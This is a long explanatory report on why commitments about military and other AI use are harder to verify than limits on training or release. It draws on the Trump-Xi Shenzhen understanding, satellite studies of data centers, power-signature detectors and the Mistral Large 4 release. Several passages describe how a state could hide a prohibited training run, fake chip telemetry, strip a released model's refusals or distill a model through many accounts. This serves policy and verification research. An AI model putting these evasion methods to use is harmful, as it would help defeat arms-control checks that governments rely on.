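# Why commitments on AI use are harder to verify than limits on training or release

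## Training limits, release limits and use commitments: what there is to verify

States that want to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) can promise one another not to train certain AI models, not to release them, or not to use them in certain ways. Verification means finding out whether the other side has kept its promise. A large training run needs chips, buildings and electricity that outsiders can see, and a release is public. A promise about use is the hardest of the three to check, because use can take place on computers that a state already owns, inside networks that no outsider can enter.

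The newest promise about AI use dates from November 19, 2026, when US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Bessent then restated the agreement in two other ways, saying that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These quotations, from AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, are one minister's description of a conversation, and they don't define "major" or "involved".

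No joint text on military AI seems to have appeared. Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued a joint "Declaration Toward Peace" in Shenzhen, which analysts described as vague, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). That article, a Reuters analysis, mentions no passage on AI in the declaration. A Chinese account of the Trump-Xi meeting does not match Bessent's. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but it reported no pledge about military decisions. A longer Chinese-language version, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (2026), adds that Trump listed superintelligence among the fields for closer cooperation,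 but it also reports no military pledge. Xi's phrase was not new, as it appears in the headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), from his visit to the White House in September.

Beijing's account of the meeting did not mention the Shenzhen understanding, but it also left out the trade truce, rare earths and chip controls, all live issues between the two governments, so the omission is not a denial. Still, anyone who later wants to hold China to the understanding has no Chinese statement of it to cite. Trump's version was also looser than Bessent's. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC the two leaders wanted at least minimal safeguards but had not gone into what "minimum" meant. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed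 to keep humans in charge of military AI* more than a week after the meeting.

In September the US and China agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the summit, Bessent said that the talks should cover ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", and that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). A warning channel helps when the state responsible for an incident wants to disclose it, but it gives neither side a way to find out what the other wants to hide.

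The nearest precedent is two years older and much narrower, covering one class of weapon and one decision. On November 16, 2024, in Lima, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) described the agreement as the first of its kind between the two countries, reached after months in which China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks altogether. China had previously declined to make any such declaration in public, while a US national security memorandum had, a month earlier, forbidden the use of AI to get around existing launch procedures. The Shenzhen commitment, if Bessent described it correctly, extends the idea to every major military action, but it is much less well documented. Some people had expected a smaller step. *Could military AI use be on the agenda* (Wang, 2026) suggested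 in May that the two sides might move to more detailed talks about the nuclear understanding itself.

The reports on Lima and Shenzhen describe no inspections or exchange of data. Officials in Washington and Beijing must therefore look elsewhere for evidence of whether their rival is complying, and the evidence available depends on how people make and run AI models.

### Making a model and running it

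Today's AI models consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights. A computer runs text or other data through the program, measures how far the output is from the correct one, changes each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference means running the finished model. Someone enters an input, such as a question or a satellite photograph, and the computer uses the weights to calculate an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a suitable computer can do this without help from the people who trained the model.

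The two activities differ in scale, and a rough calculation gives an idea of how much. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, and inference takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token that the model reads or writes. Take a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data:

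- training: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- one exchange of 1,000 tokens: 2 × 10¹¹ × 10³ = 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

The training run took as much computation as 30 billion such exchanges. A military staff that asked the model a thousand questions a day would need about 80,000 years to match it. This comparison slightly understates the computation used for inference, since models that reason at length or work in large teams use far more than 1,000 tokens per task. A company serving millions of customers can also use more computation for inference than it did for training, but the uses that worry governments do not need that many customers.

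This is why most thinking about verification starts with computing power, or "compute". *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, notes that large-scale AI development needs physical equipment, often in big data centers, which is easier to monitor than data or algorithms. The brief adds that the compute behind the most advanced models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, and that a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. These facts help an observer detect a big training run, but they help much less with detecting a use of AI that involves only a thousand questions a day.

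### Three promises

A training limit is a promise not to train AI models above a stated size or of a stated kind, so it applies before the model exists. For instance, two states might agree that neither will carry out a training run of more than 10²⁷ FLOP.

A release limit is a promise not to make a model, or its weights, available to others. A state might promise that no laboratory on its territory will publish the weights of a model that can give a novice working instructions for a biological weapon. A laboratory could still build and keep such a model, but it could not release it as an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own hardware.

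A use commitment is a promise about what AI will or will not be used for, or about who must decide when it is used. The Lima statement is the clearest example. It concerns a single decision and does not restrict which models China and the United States may build or publish.

Open-weight models are a major reason for the interest in use commitments. As long as training a model is the only way to get a capability, a training limit prevents anyone from getting it. Once someone has published weights with that capability, a state can download them and still comply fully with the training limit. No one can recall the weights after that. At two bytes per weight, the model in the calculation above takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A release limit agreed after publication comes too late for that model, so states can only agree on how people use it.

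This argument applies only to capabilities that are already available. A training limit still holds back models that nobody has trained yet, so it remains the more direct promise for anyone who worries mainly about those.

There is also a political reason, which the run-up to Shenzhen illustrates. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead in AI. Two months later Bessent counted an agreement on human involvement among the main achievements of Trump's trip, and told CNBC that it had "nothing to do with competition". The two positions are consistent if a state can make a use commitment without slowing down. A training limit would reduce the leading state's lead, while a rule that a human must take part in major military decisions would not slow its AI research, though it may put the state at a disadvantage on the battlefield, where speed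 matters.

### Four types of use commitment

"Use" covers a great deal, and promises about it differ in what would count as a breach. It helps to separate four types.

1. *No prohibited effect.* A state promises not to bring about a certain result with AI, such as an attack on a named target, say the other side's power grid. The promise leaves every model and every computer alone. A breach appears, if it appears at all, as damage at the target, and the victim must then work out who did it and whether AI had any part in it.
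2. *No prohibited task.* A state promises not to set a model to certain work, for example searching for flaws in the software of its rival's nuclear command network. Here the computation is already the breach, even if no attack ever follows and nothing outside the building changes.
3. *No AI inside a named system.* A state promises to keep AI out of, for instance, the equipment that transmits launch orders to its missiles. There is at least an object that somebody could examine, provided its owner opens it up.
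4. *A human must decide.* AI may be present in the system and may do most of the work, so long as a person takes the decision. Lima belongs here, and so does Shenzhen as Bessent reported it, although a human who is "involved" may be doing rather less than deciding.

The same software can comply with one type of commitment and breach another. The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System in the war on Iran to gather and analyze data from many sources and to recommend possible operations, as Wang reported. If a treaty banned all AI from targeting systems, installing Maven would be a breach. Under a commitment that a human must decide, installing Maven would be allowed, and compliance would depend on whether officers weighed each recommendation or approved them as fast as they appeared on the screen. Someone watching the strikes from abroad could not tell which the officers had done.

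### What it means to verify a promise

The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. Its brief lists claims about AI that somebody might want to check, including the properties of a training run, the results of safety tests, the amount of compute, and the uses of a model "at inference time". It then gives examples of what can be verified today or in the near future: how much compute there is, how the operator divides it between training and inference, where it is located, where the training data came from, and whether developers follow their safety protocols. Uses at inference time appear only in the first list. The second list is not meant to be complete, but the uses it leaves out are the hard part to verify, because someone can know that a data center uses 70% of its compute for inference without knowing what the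 inference is for.

Observers can get evidence through outside monitoring or cooperative verification. Outside monitoring uses satellites, public records or intelligence and does not need the other state's consent; arms control treaties call it "national technical means". Cooperative verification depends on the state under scrutiny admitting inspectors, allowing measuring devices on its hardware, or sharing logs that are hard to falsify. Outside monitoring works on an unwilling rival but detects only what is visible from outside or leaks. Cooperative verification can reveal more, but states resist it because evidence of compliance can also expose military or commercial secrets (the transparency-security trade-off). The host state can also end access whenever it wants. The board's brief adds that between geopolitical rivals, who lack trust and access, the hardware and software would first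 have to become secure enough to detect tampering.

Any check can miss a breach or raise a false alarm about a state that has kept its promise. Reading the same evidence more suspiciously catches more breaches but also produces more false alarms. False alarms matter because a government that wrongly believes its rival has handed military decisions to machines may feel free to do the same.

Some invented numbers show what separates a good check from a poor one. Suppose that a rival breaks a certain promise in one year out of twenty, so that before looking at any evidence the observer puts the chance of a breach this year at 5%. A good check raises an alarm in 90% of the years with a breach and in 5% of the years without one. After an alarm, the chance of a breach is

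0.05 × 0.90 / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 49%

and after a quiet year it falls to about 0.6%. An alarm from even this check is wrong about half the time, so it justifies questions rather than retaliation, while a quiet year is good grounds for confidence. Now let the check catch only 10% of breaches, with the same rate of false alarms. An alarm lifts the chance of a breach to just 9.5%. A quiet year lowers it from 5% to 4.7%, which is to say that the observer has learned next to nothing by watching for a year and seeing no violation.

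Use commitments tend to put an observer in that second position, because verifying them means proving a negative. One documented case is enough to show that a state has broken a commitment. To show that the state has kept it, an observer must know every place where a breach could have happened and have checked each one. Suppose a state declares 95 of every 100 AI chips it owns, and inspectors monitor all 95 without error. If breaches were spread randomly across the chips, the inspectors would catch 95% of them. But a state that intends to cheat will use the five in every hundred that it did not declare, so the inspectors may detect nothing even though they monitor every declared chip.

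How much the missing 5% matters depends on the promise. Training limits leave the fewest places to search, and an observer can begin by looking for buildings. A very large training run may not fit in the missing 5%, so even an incomplete list of places constrains a cheater. Inference with a model of ordinary size fits on a single server, which could be in any of a great many rooms across a country. A promise that a human will decide widens the search further, because an officer can break it by pressing a key without reading, on a machine that was declared and never altered.

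## Checking a limit on training

A training limit gives an observer something to calculate, since any amount of computation takes a certain number of chips and a certain amount of electricity. Take the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, and suppose that a rival wants to break it within 100 days. The H100, a widely used AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs up to about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. During training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so assume that they reach 40% of that speed. A hundred days last 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, which gives:

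- FLOP per chip: 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹
- chips needed: 10²⁷ / (3.5 × 10²¹) ≈ 290,000
- power, at 1.4 kW for a chip and its share of the server: about 400 MW

Newer chips change the figures a good deal. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, opened with about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, an entry in the research group's directory of data centers, that first cluster had 278,000 H100-equivalents (a unit that expresses any chip's speed as a multiple of an H100's) and needed 239 MW. One GB200 therefore does the work of about 2.5 H100s for 2.2 kW. Huawei's Ascend 910C is slower: Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, rate it at about 0.76 of an H100. The figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* imply about 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent at a site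 full of Huawei chips. The same run then needs roughly:

| Chip | Number of chips | Power for the computers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 290,000 | 400 MW |
| Nvidia GB200 | 115,000 | 250 MW |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 380,000 | 600 MW |

A state that has to rely on Huawei's chips must build the more conspicuous site. But it can also spread the run over a full year, which requires only about 79,000 H100-equivalents, so an observer who looks only for 400 MW sites would miss the violation.

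### Following the chips

The earliest evidence is the sale of the chips. Cottier and Bye assume that about four months pass between the sale of a Huawei chip and its first use, so a government with good sales data has a few months' notice. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five methods of outside monitoring: customs records, financial intelligence, satellite images, energy monitoring and whistleblowers. It also describes how a rival might respond, for example by buying through shell companies, using older chips or making its own.

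People outside governments and chip companies have to estimate how many AI chips have been sold, because the makers of most AI chips do not publish exact sales. Epoch AI, for example, estimates Nvidia's and AMD's sales from their revenue.

Smuggling makes even good records incomplete. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI started from cases reported by prosecutors and journalists, assumed that these were about a quarter of the total, and combined the result with an estimate of the resale market inside China. The interval is so wide in large part because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected, but even its lower end equals the number of H100s in the calculation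 above. The smuggled chips are probably scattered, since one vendor told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. A determined government could presumably collect them.

Chips that a country makes for itself don't pass through foreign customs. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Foreign governments can still track the components, above all high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. Foreign governments will then learn less about chip production from tracking components.

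Verifiers can do much more if the rival cooperates. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) advise them to track chips from the factory onward rather than count on finding secret data centers. They note that fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, while a lost chip is hard to tell from any other computer. In their low-tech version, states register their chips, inspectors count a sample of them, and cameras check that none leave the building. In a more technical version, verifiers would check a chip's location by how fast it responds to servers around the world, though anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the response. Existing chips would be harder to track than new ones, because millions were already in use when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and they knew of no central register.

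### Construction, cooling and power supply

Hundreds of thousands of chips need buildings, and analysts can watch those buildings go up in commercial satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the visible stages, from cleared land through foundations, a steel frame and a roof to the cooling units and substations. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, according to the report. Recent sites have often been faster. At Colossus 2, the first cluster started less than eight months after land was cleared beside an existing building. Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (2026), in *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia*, found that the first 120 MW of a Chinese campus took less than a year.

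Analysts can use the images to check what builders say. On April 21, 2025, the company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from April 3 shows that workers had not finished the foundations. In Memphis, xAI (now part of SpaceX) had permits for 15 gas turbines at its first Colossus site, but an aerial photograph showed 35. A company that generates its own electricity shows up less in the local utility's records, but it has to put the turbines outdoors. When civil rights and environmental groups sued over another xAI power plant, in nearby Southaven, they believed it had 33 turbines. State regulators then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May 2026.

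All of these analysts knew where to look. In its report, the Federation of American Scientists is much less confident about finding an unknown site, because a large data center can resemble a warehouse and a small one may occupy an ordinary office building. It considers the method best suited to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Wasil and colleagues add that a state could try to hide a site by building it underground or pumping its heat into a lake.

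Public data covers only part of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that when its public database opened in November 2025, the 13 American sites in it held about 15% of all the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered. The gaps are larger for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds, and *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that published estimates of the country's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own count covers more than 1,000 facilities. Intelligence agencies surely know more, but how much more is secret.

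### The estimate for Huawei's Horinger site

Cottier and Bye's study of Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how much an outsider can learn. They first used the type, size and number of the cooling units on the roofs to work out how much heat each building could remove, and so how much computing equipment could run inside. They left out one of the three zones because it had so few cooling towers. The four finished buildings in the other two zones came to 286 MW.

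Epoch AI then looked for signs of activity. One image showed water vapor above a cooling tower, and another showed colored "ghosts" on the fans, which meant they were turning. Three of the four buildings seemed to be running by August 2026. To allow for empty racks, Epoch AI multiplies the capacity of those three buildings by about 76%, the reported occupancy rate for the area, which gives 170 MW in use.

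No image shows what kind of chips the racks contain, so Cottier and Bye inferred it from estimates of what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of Colossus 2's 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

Satellite images support estimates of power better than estimates of chips, but comparing the sites by power alone gives a quite different result. Horinger uses about 18% as much power as Colossus 2, so an analyst who knew the cooling but not the chips would have overestimated its relative computing capacity by more than a factor of two. In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips or about power consumption. They still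 seem to be right about chips, which have to be inferred from sales estimates. Power estimates are better but still imprecise. For the first Colossus site, Epoch AI's cooling model gave a range of 200 to 500 MW, and the published capacity was 300 MW.

A training run that reached a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would take the whole Horinger site about a year at the central estimate, seven months at the top of the interval, and more than two years at the bottom. The study is therefore good evidence that the site could not complete such a run in 100 days. It is weaker evidence about the rest of China, because Horinger had taken only about 11% of the 910C chips that Huawei had sold. However, Cottier and Bye searched the country's main hubs and found only two sites that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

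### A data center is not a training run

A training limit is still not easy to verify, because satellite images show a data center and the limit applies to what happens inside it. At 40% utilization, Colossus 2 could now complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 26 days, but it would look the same in satellite images if it spent those days answering customers' questions. The first Colossus site got a new user in May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to take over all of its capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. The public knows this because SpaceX disclosed the deal in a stock market filing.

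Outside monitoring can establish a ceiling on how much training a site can do. If a site is too small for the prohibited run, its owner cannot be doing the run there, whatever the computers are used for. This argument was strong when the largest sites were small. In September 2024 the largest had about 100,000 H100-equivalents and would have needed more than nine months to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. The capacity of the largest site has since doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, and a growing number of ordinary commercial sites could break the limit in a few weeks. Construction gives months of warning that a rival will be *able* to break the limit, but once the site is operating, the only warning time left is the length of the run.

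States could avoid this problem by limiting the data centers themselves, and Wasil and colleagues treat an unauthorized data center as a violation in itself. Such a rule is far easier to check from outside, but it would forbid the large sites that companies need to serve their customers.

### Telling training from inference

Training and inference use the same kind of arithmetic, so a verifier has to tell them apart by how the chips work together. In ordinary training, each chip processes part of the data and calculates how every weight should change. The chips then combine these changes, called gradients, before starting the next step. For the model in the earlier example, one full set of gradients is 200 gigabytes, as large as the model itself, while a 1,000-token exchange with a user is only a few kilobytes.

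Scher and Thiergart want to use this difference to prevent training instead of detecting it. Inspectors would divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Text could get through, but gradients could not, at least not fast enough for an efficient large run. The inspectors would need to visit the site and keep cameras on the cables, but they would not have to read any code. The host would pay for this privacy with lost performance, since a connection slow enough to block gradients may also be too slow for images and video. (A network tap, which reads the traffic instead of restricting it, would expose more.)

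Power consumption offers another way to detect training. During training, it rises while the chips calculate and falls while they exchange gradients, about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried to pick up this rhythm with a single meter on a facility's power supply. One overheated chip can slow the whole run, so the rhythm drifts and a test for one fixed frequency loses it. They therefore used a method from sonar that follows the most likely path of a drifting signal. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method caught at least 96% of training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of the recordings without training. The meter needs to take only two readings per second, and the method does not require trusting the operator, but someone must be allowed to attach the meter and protect it.

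They also tried eight ways of hiding a training run. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step was effective, and a full day of observation still caught at least 87% of those runs, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, this variation required 93% to 267% more computation for the same result. If that held at large scale, a hidden 100-day run would take between six months and a year on the same chips. The false alarms also look manageable, since 1,000 facilities would produce about one a day, which inspectors could follow up.

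However, the power data came from a simulation, not a real data center. The method detects a regular rhythm whatever its cause, so other computing jobs with a similar cycle will trigger it, and training without a common rhythm may not.

Measurements on the chips themselves can help detect training, but they require more trust or closer access. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use. Over five rounds, they disguised training in new ways and then improved the detector. The final detector was 98.2% accurate overall, but only 43% to 87% accurate on the hardest disguised workloads that were new to it, and the low end of that range is worse than chance. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) points out that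 the operator's own software reads out these values. A state that wanted to cheat could therefore send inspectors false readings unless the hardware prevented it. The alternative is to put a separate probe on each chip's power cable, but Kimpson and colleagues expect that real agreements will rarely allow this.

Scher and Thiergart suggest making such measurements more reliable by letting an inspector see the code once. The inspector would confirm that the chips are running inference, record their power consumption, and afterward check only that their consumption stays close to that record. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) discusses the related idea of comparing the current a chip draws with the work its owner has declared.

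The most thorough check short of reading everything is to account for how the chips are used. The operator logs what every chip does, and inspectors re-run a sample of the declared jobs in a data center that both sides trust to see whether the results match. They then check whether the unexplained hours would be enough for a violation. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 700 million chip-hours on H100s. Colossus 2 can supply the equivalent of 2.7 billion in 100 days, so its operator would have to account for roughly three quarters of them to rule out such a run. For China as a whole, which had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the share over the same period would be about 85%. If a third of those chips are smuggled and unregistered, honest logs can cover at most two thirds of the total, which is too little to rule out a violation.

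Re-running a job also requires handing over the code and usually the weights, which Scher and Thiergart expect states to guard as closely as the location of their nuclear weapons. They would prefer a small secure computer beside each chip that could check the logs without revealing their contents. The computer would sit inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In 2024 they thought one version could be ready in less than two years, but most of the technical methods in their report still needed years of research. They concluded that verification was likely feasible even at short notice, mainly because inspectors on site can often stand in for missing technology.

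### Why the traces are getting weaker

An operator who wants to hide a training run can divide it among many sites. If the 290,000 H100s are split among 58 buildings with 5,000 chips each, every building needs about 7 MW, far below the size that satellite analysts can reliably recognize. Sending 200 gigabytes of gradients between sites over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes 160 seconds, which is far too slow if the chips must exchange gradients every second. To avoid this delay, the operator can let each site train on its own for many steps and combine the results only occasionally. Training this way is somewhat less efficient, but it undermines the plan to block training with slow connections.

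There is little evidence on how well dividing a training run across sites works at the largest scale. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a vendor's blog post, reports that China opened a computing network across 40 cities in December 2025 and claims that it achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. Even if the figure is right, it does not show that anyone has trained a leading model that way. Companies that operate openly keep building single sites of record size. Scher and Thiergart warn against reading too much into this, because companies choose the cheapest method and a state that is hiding something may accept a more expensive one. MIRI, which published their report, adds in its 2026 *Summary* that monitoring only the large sites would push cheaters toward small ones. Dividing a run does not reduce the number of chips it needs, which is a good reason to track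 chips.

Changes in how developers train models are a separate problem. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Producing the attempts is inference, which by the rule of thumb given earlier takes 2 FLOP per weight for each token, while learning from a token takes 6. If the developer keeps one attempt in four, inference accounts for 8 FLOP out of every 14, and separate groups of chips can do the two jobs. A detector that looks for the steady rhythm of training would have much less to find. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* describes a disguise that works similarly, by making small updates to the weights between long stretches of inference, though this slows the training.

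Here verifying a training limit starts to pose the same problem as verifying a use commitment, because the inspector has to find out what a stretch of inference is for. The literature on training limits contains little guidance on how to do that. Wasil and colleagues mention agreements not to use AI in nuclear systems or military research, but leave the question of how to detect such uses to future work.

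Better algorithms also reduce the computation that a given capability requires. Scher and Thiergart expected this to make dangerous training runs possible with less and less hardware, and MIRI's 2026 overview still lists the growing pace of such progress among the main challenges. Suppose, for illustration, that the requirement halves every year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁷ FLOP takes an eighth of that, or about 36,000 H100s and 50 MW for 100 days. A 50 MW site is the smallest for which the Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite images, and the run would be legal under the original limit. Negotiators could lower the limit every year to keep up, but each reduction would give inspectors more and smaller buildings to watch.

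## Checking a limit on release

An observer can check a limit on release without most of this work. A developer that publishes a model wants people to use it, so it puts the weights on a public website or opens a service to anyone with an account. Analysts working for a rival government can download the model or sign up like any other customer, so they don't need inspectors or satellite images.

### Identifying a released model

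Analysts start by finding the posting or the service, usually by reading the news. They then have to establish which model it is, because a prohibited model can appear under an unfamiliar name, and a supposed leak can be an old model that someone has relabeled.

If analysts can download the weights, they can compare the files with those of known models. The simplest way is to compare hashes, which are short codes that a program computes from each file. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the model is new. Analysts can then compare the weights themselves. Developers usually start training from random numbers, so the weights of two separately trained models are almost uncorrelated. For two lists of n unrelated numbers, chance alone produces a correlation of about 1/√n, or one in a million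 for a trillion weights. If one model was adapted from another, the correlation is far higher. A developer could disguise a model's origin by reordering its internal units, which moves the weights around without changing any output. Analysts would have to reverse the reordering before comparing the weights.

Analysts can see only the outputs of a public service, but they can send the same prompts to the service and to a model they already know, and count how often both rank the same next token as most likely. They also need to know how often unrelated models agree, since many tokens are easy to predict.

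Finally, they check whether the limit covers the model. This takes little testing if the limit is on publishing any model above a certain size, but a limit on models that can do something dangerous requires a test of that ability and an agreed threshold. The two governments may disagree about the result of that test even when neither disputes that the model was released.

### How quickly outsiders could check Mistral Large 4

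On October 6, 2026, the French company Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4, a model with about a trillion weights. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Mistral would release the weights on October 27, after about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities. Some ten hours later, yam News' *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026) reported that an outside testing company, Artificial Analysis, had given the preview 38 points on its general index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 64th among 225 models. Artificial Analysis may have had early access, so its tests could have taken longer than ten hours.

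The weights went up on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, on October 29, the same date as the site's announcement, *Welcome Le Chonk* (merve, 2026). Mistral also supplied a compressed version that runs on four Nvidia B200 chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The software company Unsloth made much smaller copies. *Mistral Large 4*, Unsloth's guide to running them, lists the smallest at 233 gigabytes, compared with about 1.1 terabytes for the original, and recommends a computer with at least 256 gigabytes of memory, such as a Mac Studio. The smallest copy's top choice for the next token matched the original's 90.6% of the time, and a 605-gigabyte copy's matched 97.8% of the time. Analysts who found one of these files would see that its hash differed from the original's, but they could still recognize the model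 by its behavior.

Outsiders could therefore confirm within a day that the model was public and start testing it. Mistral made this easier than a government in breach of a treaty would. Unsloth thanked the company for "day zero access", without which the first working copies might have taken some days longer.

Mistral trained the model further between the preview and the release, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming, rose from 28% to 41%. A finding that the preview stayed below some threshold would not have covered the model that Mistral published three weeks later. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) gives the released model 26 points on Artificial Analysis's general index, down from 38 for the preview. Artificial Analysis had moved from version 4.3.2 of the index to version 5.0.1 in between, so the lower score does not show that the model had become worse.

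Refusals can also make test results misleading. Large 4 scored 79% on CyberGym-E2E, which tests whether a model can reproduce and repair real software flaws. Maier explains that several leading closed models score close to zero on that test because they refuse the task, so a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about hacking. That figure describes the model as published, and anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. A fair test for a release limit would use a copy of the model whose refusals the testers had already removed.

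Downloading the weights also does not reveal how the developer made them. Franzen reports that Mistral used 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, while Maier gives 3,800, and nobody can tell from the files which number is right. With either number, two months of training comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the assumptions used earlier for GB200 chips, a fiftieth of the 10²⁷ FLOP limit in the earlier examples. A state could comply with such a training limit and still publish a model that finds flaws in other people's software, which is a good reason to negotiate about release separately.

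### Forms of release that outsiders cannot see

"Release" covers several arrangements, and an outsider can see less and less of them as the circle of recipients shrinks.

| Form of release | Who gets the model | What a rival can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Anyone | The model itself, at any time |
| Public service | Anyone with an account | Its answers, while the service runs |
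| Selected customers | Those the developer chooses | Announcements, leaks, customers who talk |
| Transfer to an ally | One government or company | Whatever its intelligence agencies learn |

Mistral's Large 4 went through the first three. During the preview, outsiders could question the model but not inspect it, and Mistral could have changed it at any time while keeping the same name. According to Maier, a version with reduced moderation goes only to vetted partners. Stanciuc noted that Mistral described its early testers only as governments and enterprises. The public knows about these arrangements because Mistral chose to mention them, but still doesn't know who most of the recipients are.

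A transfer to an ally can leave even less evidence. Sending 1.1 terabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 15 minutes, and a courier carrying a drive avoids the network. Negotiators could limit only publication, which is easy to check but permits private transfers. Limiting every transfer would cover more of the danger, but private transfers are about as hard to check as a use commitment.

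Theft also makes a limit on release harder to check. If hackers steal a model's weights from a state's laboratory, another party has the model even though the state has not released it. Outsiders may learn of the theft only if the thief sells the copy, publishes it or uses it carelessly. Even then, they cannot easily tell whether the weights were stolen or given away, and a government that had secretly given a model to an ally would have a strong reason to claim it was stolen.

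Some of a model's abilities can spread even if its weights stay with its developer. In distillation, another developer sends the model many questions, saves the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Suppose a copier wants a million answers of 1,000 tokens each. At the $2.10 per million output tokens that Mistral charges for Large 4, the answers cost about $2,100. If the copier spreads the questions over 1,000 accounts and 100 days, each account sends ten a day, which looks like ordinary use. Training a model with 100 billion weights on these answers takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about four hours on 100 H100s. That training run is much too small for any of the checks on a training limit to detect.

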